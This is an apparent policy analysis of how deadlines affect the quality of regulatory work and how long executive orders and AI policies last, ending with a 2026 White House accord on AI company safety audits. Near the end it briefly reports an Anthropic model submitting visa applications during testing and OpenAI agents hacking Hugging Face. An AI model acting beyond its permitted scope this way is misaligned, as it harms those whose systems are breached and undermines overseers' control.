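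The bunching of decisions near deadlines is well established. These decisions probably carry extra risk, but nobody knows how much. A less than twofold increase is more plausible than a sevenfold increase in withdrawals.

### Rushing to meet dates that nobody set

One way around the problem of hard cases is to look at dates unrelated to how long a drug has been under review. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) does this with calendar dates, using more than 8,000 approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for almost 19% of them, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also surged at the end of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not in the Asian countries, and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries but not in the United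 States.

Cohen and colleagues know of no formal calendar-year target at any of these agencies. The FDA reports its output by fiscal year, which ends in September. The researchers conclude that officials like to finish pending work before a break.

In both the United States and the European Union, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs, although the American estimate is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. When December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10% more reports.

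The researchers tested other explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel in their chemistry or biological target. Companies did not seem to time risky applications for a December decision, since drugs whose review was due that month were no more harmful than others. Reports of side effects are a poor measure of harm because popular drugs collect more of them, but the American results held after the researchers adjusted for each drug's sales.

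Cohen and colleagues also roughly estimated how many deaths rushed review causes. About 77 drugs a year win approval in December in the United States and Europe, and a drug approved at another time collects about 1,200 reports of harm on average. A 20% increase for the December drugs would mean about 18,500 extra reports a year. If 7.6% of those involve a death, as American reports do, rushed review leads to about 1,400 deaths a year, and under other assumptions as many as 9,000. This assumes that a calmer review would have prevented every extra reported death, which is surely too strong. Cohen and colleagues also caution that the net effect on the public is unclear. They can count reported harms but not the patients whom an earlier approval helped.

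The study suggests that officials would still rush if an executive order had no deadline, because they would still be working toward holidays, year-ends and a change of president.

### Less time for analysis

The effect of having less time is easier to isolate among patent examiners. They spend an average of 19 hours on an application, according to the legal scholars Frakes and Wasserman. The Patent and Trademark Office cuts the time allowed per application by 10 to 15% with each promotion, so examiners in the top pay grade get about half as long as those in the bottom one.

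Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed the same examiners as promotions reduced their time to review each application. After a promotion, examiners scrutinized applications less and granted more of them. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that, in their analysis of 1.4 million applications, senior examiners (GS-14) had a grant rate 29% higher than junior ones (GS-7). Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling examination time would lower the patent office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

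Patent law makes rushed examiners err toward granting patents. The patent office presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner has to find a reason to refuse it, usually by searching for earlier inventions. An examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason grants the patent.

Promotion also brings experience, and veteran examiners may grant more patents because they recognize good applications sooner. Following the same examiners over time doesn't fully rule this out. But experience builds gradually, while the hours allowed drop immediately on promotion, so a change in behavior at each promotion suggests that the hours are the cause. The claim that the extra patents are bad also assumes that examiners with enough time are right on average.

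The Patent Office also has trouble with bunching. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General described an internal Patent Office report on two practices. "End-loading" means saving up work for the last days of a quarter, which may harm its quality even when the examiner meets or exceeds the production target. "Mortgaging" means handing in unfinished work to get credit for it, then completing it properly later. An agency does much the same when it posts a thin document on the due date and promises a fuller one later.

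End-loading jumped when the office introduced working from home. The main harm seems to have been a delay in the final decision on an application. One would expect this where a later round rechecks a rushed first review, and it suggests that a second round can correct much of the harm.

A manager might try to reduce end-loading by replacing one big deadline with steady pressure. Frakes and Wasserman (2024), in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives*, warn that this could remove a benefit of a single deadline, which lets people spend longer on difficult cases and make up the time on easy ones. Monthly milestones in an executive order might prevent a last-minute scramble but also give the agency less freedom to spend time on the hardest parts of the problem.

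### Less outside comment

When time is short, an agency can easily cut outside comment, because waiting for it takes weeks and the agency controls whether to ask. Gersen and O'Connell found that rules with deadlines were more likely to be issued as interim final rules, where the agency issues a binding rule first and takes comments afterwards. They also found that many courts excuse an agency for skipping required procedures when Congress has set it a deadline. This gives agencies a reason to welcome a tight deadline, since it can free them from a slow and costly process.

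The finding is an association, and deadlines may not be the cause. Congress may set them mostly for urgent problems, where an agency would have wanted to act before taking public comment anyway. The finding also concerns deadlines set by statute. A president's deadline gives an agency less legal cover, because an order cannot waive a procedure that Congress requires. Presidents mostly ask for guidance, however, which usually needs no comment period.

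The drug data support the same conclusion. The FDA can put a difficult application before an advisory committee of outside experts, which discusses the label as well as the drug. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs under the deadline system were significantly less likely to go to a committee before approval than drugs from the years without deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline seemed even less likely to, although only one of two statistical models supports that. Losing this review probably mattered, because committees discussed the label at each of 26 meetings on new drugs in 2008, and only two of those discussions were cursory.

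A missed deadline can leave time for comment. If the FTC had issued a final policy statement on AI by its March 2026 deadline, it would have heard the objections of state attorneys general only afterwards, perhaps in court.

### Rules hurried out before a change of president

The end of a president's term is a deadline that no agency can extend. O'Connell (2008), in *Political Cycles of Rulemaking*, used Unified Agenda data from 1983 to 2003 to see how agencies respond. Many finished more rules in the last quarter of an administration than at other times, and they also started new ones. George H. W. Bush's agencies opened nearly 50% more rulemakings with public comment in his final quarter than Bill Clinton's did in his, although the press paid far more attention to Clinton.

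A change in Congress can have a similar effect. Cabinet departments as a whole completed slightly more regulatory actions after the 1994 election, which gave Republicans control of Congress, than in Clinton's last quarter.

These figures show that agencies hurry, but they don't measure whether the hurried rules are worse. Whether a rule survives is a poor measure of its quality, since a new president may cancel good work for political reasons. In its last months, the Clinton administration issued efficiency standards for washing machines, which George W. Bush kept, and workplace rules on repetitive strain, which Congress and Bush overturned. The difference may well reflect how much businesses disliked each rule.

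One earlier case shows that a rule rushed in this way may never be finished. In August 1992, George H. W. Bush's Transportation Department proposed looser limits on how long truck drivers could go between breaks. The department received almost 68,000 comments and petition signatures and never finished the rule. The new Clinton administration withdrew the proposal within two weeks.

### What is known about the quality of AI guidance

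There is much less evidence about AI deadlines. Stanford HAI's tracker for Biden's 2023 order passed the Labor Department's guidance even though the guidance left out a required topic, the possibility that AI might displace workers.

Agencies still sought public comment under that order, publishing seven requests for information or comments in the first 90 days. Comparing NIST's draft guidelines with the final versions would roughly show what the comments added, but not how much another year would have improved the guidelines. Stanford HAI's researchers expected some strain, writing in February 2024 that agencies would have to turn vast amounts of information into rules and guidance as the comment periods closed. They also listed the tight schedule among the reasonable excuses for agencies that disclosed little about their work, so haste may make documents harder to judge as well as lower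 their quality.

The 2026 order on frontier models gave the NSA and the other agencies 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a testing framework, much less than the 270 days NIST had for its guidelines. A 30-day comment period would have taken up half of the 60 days. The White House took comments from a few large companies instead. It's unclear whether this was due more to the short deadline or to a preference for secrecy.

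The Federation of American Scientists (2026) makes the most specific criticism of the approach in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*. The think tank's main objection is that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, and no technical expert outside that process can catch a mistake. It also objects that the order has no public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that are to get early access to the strongest models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company should qualify.

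The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the evaluation standards. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that another layer of review would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centers already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the department.

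Those contracts are also a weakness of the proposal. The centers have the advantage of not depending on AI developers for money. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a center would be checking the work of an agency within the department that funds it. Such a check would be better than none, but it would be far from independent.

The critique is about the scheme's design rather than the time allowed for it. The same person sets the standard and applies it, and another six months would not have changed that. If the federation is right that suitable centers were already under contract, the 60-day deadline does not excuse the lack of an outside check either.

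### The case for deadlines

The main argument for a deadline is that some work never gets done without one. Gersen and O'Connell accept that deadlines can lower the quality of decisions, but point out that a deadline can also force a reluctant agency to do something useful. A mediocre guideline may be better than none. A hurried document should therefore be compared with what the agency would have produced without the deadline, which may be a better document two years later or nothing at all.

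Even the researchers who found harm at the FDA don't conclude that the deadlines were a mistake. Carpenter and colleagues write that the deadlines may still have done more good than harm, since patients got new treatments sooner. Cohen and colleagues write that if regulators are normally too cautious, a quicker and laxer review could bring them closer to the right standard, even with more side effects, though they doubt that anyone would choose to relax the standard only in December.

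More time also doesn't help if the necessary information doesn't exist yet. Schick, Miller and colleagues concluded that the later safety problems seemed impossible to detect from the data available during review. In the Downing study, drugs that had a safety event typically had their first one about four years after approval, once many more patients had taken them. If AI is similar, an agency may learn more by publishing guidance early and watching how companies use it than by spending another year on the first edition.

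Slow work can also be out of date by the time it is finished, and this is a bigger danger for AI than for most subjects. If guidelines for testing AI models take three years to write, they will describe models that nobody uses any more, whereas a drug's chemistry stays the same during FDA review.

### How far the drug findings carry over

Work on AI very likely bunches around deadlines too, as the cluster of products that agencies released in late April 2024 under Biden's order suggests. The incentive is also similar. Carpenter and colleagues point out that everyone can see a missed date at once, whereas the damage from a poor decision is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear. This is even more true of AI guidance. Doctors and drug companies report side effects to a central database, but NIST has no comparable way to learn that a company followed its guidelines and had an accident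 anyway.

The size of the effect at the FDA, which is disputed, does not carry over to executive deadlines. The FDA risked losing fees and staff if it was late, while an agency that misses a president's deadline often faces no penalty. An executive deadline should therefore cause less rushing, but it will also do less to speed up the work. But the FDA's deadlines came with money, and its drug center grew from about 1,000 employees in 1981 to 2,400 in 2005. Executive orders usually add tasks without adding staff, so if an agency does take the deadline seriously, its staff could be under more pressure than the FDA's were.

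Deadlines should also cause a different kind of failure in AI guidance than in drug review. A drug reviewer has to approve or reject a fixed application, whereas an agency writing guidance can meet almost any deadline by covering less. Poor AI guidance is therefore more likely to be incomplete than wrong, as with the Labor Department's missing section on displacement or the 2026 framework's reported failure to define "state-of-the-art". If Carpenter and colleagues are right that the effects of the FDA's rushed work appeared mainly in drug labels, the parallel is discouraging, because most AI guidance, like a label, consists of instructions for using something safely.

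But an agency can revise guidance much more easily than it can undo the harm from a drug that patients have already taken. Cohen and colleagues suggest putting drugs approved in a rush into a "holding tank" for one more evaluation in January before they go on sale. A president could similarly set one deadline for a usable draft and another, some months later, for a version that answers outside comments. NIST already does something close to this by publishing drafts.

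The closest match to drug approval is the review of a particular model before its release. Under the 2026 order's voluntary scheme, a developer can presumably release the model once the government's 30 days are up, so reviewers, like patent examiners, have to find a problem before their time runs out. If they behave as examiners do, too little time will mostly cause them to miss dangerous models rather than hold back safe ones.

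## How long executive orders and their results last

Presidents have formally revoked about a quarter of the executive orders signed since 1937, but that rate is a poor guide to how long orders on AI last. Joe Biden's 2023 order lasted 448 days. In May 2026, Donald Trump called off the signing of an order on frontier models, then signed a weaker version 12 days later. Much of the work done under Biden's order outlived it, but the order's main requirement for frontier developers did not.

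### What predicts revocation

The main statistical study of revocation, *To Revoke or Not Revoke* by the political scientist Sharece Thrower (2017), applied survival analysis to executive orders from 1937 to 2013. Medical researchers use this method to study how long patients live. For each year that an order is still in force, the method estimates the risk that a president will revoke it. It can include orders that are still in force at the end of the study, even though nobody knows how long they will last, and it can account for conditions that change, such as who is president.

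As Foster summarizes the results in *Persistent unilateral action*, an order was more likely to last if it had strong backing in a statute, if later presidents agreed with the one who signed it, and if the signer had faced a hostile Congress. Thrower's explanation for the last result is that a president who expects trouble from Congress signs a more moderate order, which successors have less reason to cancel. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower also cites preliminary evidence from the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige that orders last longer when agencies deliberate over them for longer. If so, rushing an order may shorten its life as well as lower its quality.

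The size of these effects is uncertain. Unsigned reading notes on Knowt, *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, put the reduction in risk at 20% for orders signed under divided government and 30% for those with recent statutory authority. But Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, corrected errors in the data, extended it to January 2021 and got less stable results. In a supplement, they report that changing the control variables could make most of the effects positive, negative or statistically insignificant. The effect of disagreement between presidents held up best.

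Many of the revocations in Thrower's data were routine cleanup. In a single order in 1986, Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 earlier orders, about 23% of all the revocations. The White House called them "obsolete or inactive", so revoking them changed little policy.

Lowande and Poznansky therefore used a simpler measure, whether a president revoked an order during the next full presidential term. Presidents revoked 11% of orders in that period. Revocation was about 4.5 percentage points more likely when the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points more likely when the signer's party had also controlled Congress.

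One theory is that some orders last because their results are hard to undo. A president can't take back land the government has sold or make published information secret again. Presidents have revoked 21% of the orders that directly release, move or assign government property or staff, compared with 30% of other orders. Most AI orders are in the second group, because they tell agencies to write reports, guidance and rules. Orders in that group have also become more common. Until the early 1950s, most orders had effects that were hard to reverse, but since Reagan only about one in five has.

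An order can also stay in force while its content changes. According to *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on how presidents alter existing orders, presidents later changed half of the orders signed between 1949 and 2013, amending 21% and revoking 31%.

### Why past averages may no longer hold

New presidents used to reverse few of their predecessors' orders, and they took their time. In Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017), James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee counted 4,244 orders from Harry Truman to Barack Obama. Successors had reversed 508 of them, or 12%, and only 5% of those reversals came in a new president's first 30 days. (The count credits no president except George W. Bush with more than 52 reversals, so it must leave out most of Reagan's 1986 order.)

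In his second term, Trump revoked 104 of Biden's 162 orders within a year, according to a count by the Washington Times (2026). That is 64%, although the article gives 62%. It is also far more than earlier incoming presidents revoked. According to *Between Two Fires*, Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's on taking office, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's in 2017.

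Even orders that survived hostile presidents in the past have become less safe. Lowande and Poznansky gave the example of the Environmental Protection Agency's work on environmental justice. Bush and, in his first term, Trump both opposed that work but left Clinton's order on the subject in force. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, almost 31 years after Clinton issued it.

The risk to an AI order after a change of party is probably well above 11%, because most of the orders behind the historical averages were routine, while AI orders are prominent and set policy on a disputed subject. However, one president's first year doesn't establish a new pattern, and a successor from the same party may behave quite differently.

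### How much time an order signed in September 2026 has

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that agencies are to use "super intelligence" instead in official documents and communications.

The next president takes office on January 20, 2029, so from September 29, 2026, the order has 844 days before a new president can revoke it.

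Changing a term is quick, but a substantial product can take most of this period to complete. The table shows how long different products of an order signed that day would be in place before the inauguration. The last row uses the average delay of 386 days that Gersen and O'Connell found for rules with statutory deadlines.

| Product | Finished | Days in place by January 20, 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Report due in 60 days, on time | November 28, 2026 | 784 |
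| Guidance due in 270 days, on time | June 26, 2027 | 574 |
| Rule that takes one year | September 29, 2027 | 479 |
| Rule that takes two years | September 29, 2028 | 113 |
| Rule due in one year but 386 days late | October 19, 2028 | 93 |

The new Congress in 2029 could also overturn a rule finished in autumn 2028. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can overturn a recent rule by simple majorities if the president agrees, and a new Congress gets a fresh chance to do this with rules from the last months of the old one.

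Even though no court will enforce it, a deadline can help an agency's work last. An agency that delivers early gives companies and other agencies more time to start relying on the work before a new president reviews it.

### The end of Executive Order 14110

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's main AI order, hours after taking office on January 20, 2025. It was one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda that he revoked together.

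This cancelled the order's unfinished tasks but didn't automatically undo what agencies had already produced. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, Trump ordered a review that covered this work. Where the review found a conflict with the new policy, agency heads had to suspend, revise or rescind the action, or propose to do so. If that took time, they had to grant "all available exemptions" in the meantime, according to CustomsMobile's reprint of the order. An agency could therefore stop applying a requirement well before formally repealing it.

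The products met different fates:

| Product | State on January 20, 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting by frontier developers | Survey begun, permanent rule only proposed | Cancelled |
| Budget-office memoranda on AI | In force | Rewritten in April 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Operating | Renamed and given a new focus in June 2025 |
| NIST guidance | Some final, some in draft | Kept |
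| Testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | In force | Kept |

Commerce had begun collecting reports from frontier developers through a survey, but needed a rule to collect them regularly. In September 2024 it proposed one, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The rule would have made reporting mandatory for computing providers and developers of powerful models, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). Companies would have had to report every quarter and answer the bureau's follow-up questions (Steptoe, *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*).

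Commerce published the proposal 317 days after Biden signed the order, which left 131 days before the change of president. Rulemaking takes one to two years on average, so the department had little chance of finishing. It had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order. Although the requirement was based on a statute, the Defense Production Act, that act allows but does not require a president to collect such information, so the new administration could stop. AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal* points out that Trump's replacement order did not mention the subject.

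The budget-office (OMB) memoranda, M-24-10 on using AI and M-24-18 on buying it, survived in a different form. OMB's new memorandum on AI use explicitly replaced M-24-10, so Stanford HAI is right to describe it as rescinded. Precision Federal's *EO 14110 Federal AI Executive Order Status*, a vendor's guide, still lists both memoranda as binding in 2026.

But the vendor's guide is right that much of the old structure remains. Agencies still have chief AI officers and publish inventories of how they use AI. The new memorandum keeps special precautions for risky uses, although it replaces Biden's two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, with one, "high-impact" AI. OMB could not easily have dropped the inventories, since Congress had required them in a 2022 law. No law required most agencies to have a chief AI officer, so the Trump administration presumably kept these officials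 because it found them useful.

Revoking Biden's order could not abolish the AI Safety Institute, although many people associate the two. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI* explains that Commerce had created the institute inside NIST under powers it already held. Executive Order 14179 did not address the institute's future, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* noted. In June 2025 Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on foreign AI systems.

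The testing agreements also continued. The institute had signed its first ones with Anthropic and OpenAI under Biden, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order*. They gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. In September 2025, both companies described further work with the renamed center. The center announced new agreements in 2026 but had to withdraw the announcement. But the agreements were weak oversight. The Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company.

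NIST's guidance remained available because revoking an order doesn't withdraw an agency's publications. The guidance includes a profile on the risks of generative AI, which NIST finished in July 2024 under Biden's order. The profile supplements NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which was required by a 2020 law and predates the order. However, the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

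A policy can also outlast the order that introduced it. The law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* noted that the list of orders Trump revoked on his first day did not include Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, which offered federal land for data centers. Trump revoked that order in July 2025, after 190 days, but his replacement order also directs departments to offer federal land. Both presidents wanted more data centers, so the revocation mainly changed the terms of the offer.

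### The tasks that came back

According to the Congressional Research Service, some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, resemble those in Biden's. Both orders sought information about the cyber capabilities of frontier models, and both promoted the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities and the hiring of technical specialists. Rehiring has been slow, and the U.S. Tech Force, the hiring program that Trump's order expands, had brought in only 10 people when he signed it, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

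The return of these tasks suggests they met a need that didn't depend on which party was in power. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order as a sharp turn for an administration that began by removing Biden's AI policies. Washington Technology attributes much of the change to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities.

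But participation under Trump's new order is voluntary, whereas Biden's order required developers to report. The Congressional Research Service also sees a continuing shift in focus from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to security against outside threats. The new order came 498 days after the revocation, a gap longer than the time Biden's order was in force. During that gap, the government could get early access to frontier models only through voluntary agreements.

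### A formal rule that lasted four months

Rules usually last longer than orders. Thrower writes in *Trump's executive orders can make change* that orders "are not as durable as laws or regulations". An agency normally has to go through the full rulemaking procedure again to repeal an ordinary rule. Congress can postpone a law, but only by passing another.

The "diffusion rule" on AI chips is an exception. Commerce published it on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office. It would have required a license to export advanced AI chips to most of the world, with exemptions for 18 close allies and limits on how much computing power many other countries could buy. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it. On May 13, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The rule had lasted 118 days, about a quarter as long as Biden's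 AI order.

Commerce could act this quickly partly because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual rulemaking procedure. Biden's officials used the exemption to issue the diffusion rule without first taking comments on a proposal, and Trump's officials could use it to remove the rule. The promise not to enforce the rule had an even faster effect, since companies no longer had a reason to prepare. The rule was also easier to drop because companies didn't have to comply right away, so nobody had yet built a business around its main provisions.

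Rules are generally less fragile than executive orders because the usual procedure for making a rule also protects it. An administration that avoids the procedure to save time gives up much of that protection.

### An order called off before the signing

Presidents can also abandon their own policies. Lowande and Poznansky found that about 29% of all revocations were by the president who had signed the order.

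The 2026 order on frontier models was shelved before Trump eventually signed it. He was due to sign it on May 21, and the White House had invited leading AI executives to the ceremony. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House cancelled the event after an overnight campaign by prominent technology figures, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he didn't want a "blocker" to the American lead over China.

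Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2. The draft had offered the government access to covered frontier models for up to 90 days before developers shared them with other trusted partners, and the signed version cut this to 30. The signed version also required the Commerce secretary to work through the director of NIST on the classified benchmark, according to Washington Technology. Lennett reports that the May draft already contained the ban on mandatory licensing, so the ban was not a concession to the critics.

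It is unclear how much the shorter period will reduce what the government learns. Access is voluntary, so a company that disliked a 90-day wait might have refused to take part, and 30 days with most developers could teach the government more than 90 days with a few. But a model that needs two months of testing no longer gets it. The White House made the change in 12 days without a public proposal or comment period. Most outsiders knew of the earlier version only because reporters had seen drafts.

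### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework shows that work begun under an executive deadline can last. In February 2013, Obama signed Executive Order 13636 on the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. It gave NIST 240 days to publish a preliminary framework and one year to publish the final version. After a government shutdown, NIST delivered the preliminary version 12 days late, but it met the deadline for the final one, publishing it on February 12, 2014.

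The framework is a voluntary guide to managing the risk of cyberattacks. The first edition organized the work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. NIST wrote it with companies, through public workshops and requests for comment. It described goals rather than particular products, and a company could fit its existing security standards into the framework instead of replacing them.

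In December 2014, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, which gave NIST a continuing duty to support voluntary, industry-led cybersecurity standards for critical infrastructure, so this work no longer depended on Obama's order. In 2017 Trump went further than Obama and ordered federal agencies to use the framework. NIST revised it in 2018 and published a second edition in February 2024, under Biden.

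The timing helped because Obama signed the order less than a month into his second term, so the final version was in use for almost three years before he left office. Biden signed his AI order with less than 15 months left in his term.

### What the survivors share

Most of the surviving work had a legal basis outside the order. The AI Safety Institute relied on Commerce's existing powers, while Congress required the AI inventories and backed NIST's work on cybersecurity. But a statute that only permits a policy isn't enough to make it last. Statutes authorized both the reporting requirement and the diffusion rule, and both ended because those statutes didn't require the executive branch to continue them.

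The results that survived were also finished and in use. A new president can drop a proposed rule by doing nothing, but has to act to close a working office or withdraw a published guide. Foster's theory that some policies strengthen the groups that benefit from them, which can then defend those policies against a hostile president, helps explain why use matters. Foster's example is Obama's decision not to enforce federal drug laws against cannabis businesses that states had legalized. The industry grew, and although Trump's first administration cancelled the written policy, it does not appear to have resumed enforcement. Companies that train their staff on the Cybersecurity Framework also have a reason to want it to continue, although they are a much less obvious political force.

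Less encouragingly, almost none of the surviving work forces AI companies to do anything. The testing agreements are voluntary, NIST's documents are advice, and OMB's memoranda bind only agencies. The main product of Biden's order that placed a duty on frontier developers disappeared. This may be because companies fight requirements harder than advice, or because the requirement was unfinished and the new president opposed it anyway. There are too few cases to tell these explanations apart.

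Foster also suggests that orders may look fragile partly because of the policies presidents use them for. Policies with strong support can get through Congress, so orders are left for those with weak support, which have few defenders when a new president arrives. On this view, a reporting requirement for frontier developers would have been vulnerable in any legal form unless it gained more support.

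The testing framework under Executive Order 14409 shares some advantages with the results of earlier orders that lasted. It is voluntary, it has existed since August 2026 at the latest, and by January 2029 it will have been in use for more than two years. But NIST's cybersecurity guide gained users because anyone could read it and build on it, while the White House has kept the testing framework's text private. Only the few companies that take part can come to rely on it, and a later president could drop it without most outsiders knowing what had changed.

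## Company safety pledges with dates agreed with the White House

The White House can also agree dates directly with AI companies. In December 2026, six companies accepted five safety deadlines, all before February 2027. These are voluntary commitments, public promises to the government that no law requires. The companies will probably meet most of the deadlines, because the dates are mainly for starting work. For example, each company has until New Year's Eve to hire a safety auditor, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing.

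### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) names the six leaders as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which made safety promises to the Biden White House in 2023, did not sign.

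Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the four commitments as layers. Each company promised to:

- adopt internal controls that track what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking into other systems;
- monitor those controls internally;
- bring in an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work;
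- set up a committee of its board to evaluate the reports of the internal and external auditors.

Listed companies handle their financial reporting in much the same way. Managers run the controls, internal and external auditors test them, and a board committee reads the results. But in finance, American law defines what makes an auditor independent, and a listed company must file audited accounts no later than 90 days after its financial year ends. The accord had no dates. Desai (2026) adds in *Schellman CEO* that it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these points open, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

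The accord also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. On the day of the signing, before the text was public, Gold and Talcott (2026) reported in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that House Speaker Mike Johnson had spoken of "consequences" for companies that fall short. The text only suggests that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

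In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it put too much faith in self-policing. Zuckerberg called it "a start". According to Rugaber and colleagues, the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord in some form, or had promised them before, so keeping part of it may not require them to change anything.

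### The task force

At the signing, Trump said a committee of about ten people would oversee the arrangement. A government task force called the Super Intelligence Force now oversees it. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman, and the task force's first action was to tell AI companies to report any such rogue behavior and fix it immediately. This instruction did not come from the accord's four commitments. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes it as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the accord gives it no penalty to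 apply.

The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter. This started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. If the 120 days run from that meeting, they end on February 12, 2027, twelve days after the last of the companies' deadlines. The period could easily end before any auditor has reported.

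### What the five dates measure

The companies agreed on the dates at a meeting with the task force on December 3, 65 days after signing the accord. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Semafor first reported the dates, citing an administration official, and the White House published them that evening in a statement on X. Semafor's report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), mentions deadlines for "four central goals". One of those goals, technical controls, has two deadlines, so there are five in total.

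| Due | Commitment | What would be enough to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Assigning staff; an existing team may count |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A signed contract |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | A published plan |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | A document that the company writes for itself |
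| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | One meeting, or a serious attempt to hold one |

The deadline for an internal team is the easiest to meet, because several of these companies have had safety teams for years. Meeting it doesn't show whether managers listen to the team, which matters more. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored concerns its staff raised about the security of its models months before its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Managers could ignore a new team in the same way if it has no power to delay a release.

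Hiring an auditor is a bigger change, at least for a company that has never let outsiders examine its controls. But the deadline applies only to the contract. As Stan points out, the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The company and the auditor can also agree on a narrow scope, and Desai warns that customers might then mistake limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. None of the five commitments requires a company to name its auditor or publish the findings. A deadline for the first report would be more useful than one for the contract. It would also be practical, since the American accountants' institute has just helped launch a service for AI agents that includes quarterly retesting.

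The roadmap is the only one of the five pledges that a company has to announce, so outsiders can check it on January 1. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" and to keep models from entering technical systems in unexpected ways. However, the roadmap will contain further dates that each company chooses for itself. The Environmental Protection Agency was late with Clean Air Act rules even when it chose its own dates, and these companies may be late too.

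The minimum standards are "internal", so the six companies may each write different ones, and none has to show them to anybody. The dates are also in an awkward order, because a company hires its auditor a month before it has to have any standards for the auditor to test. The auditor could spend that month helping to write the standards, but it would then be judging its own work, which is one of the conflicts of interest that worry Desai.

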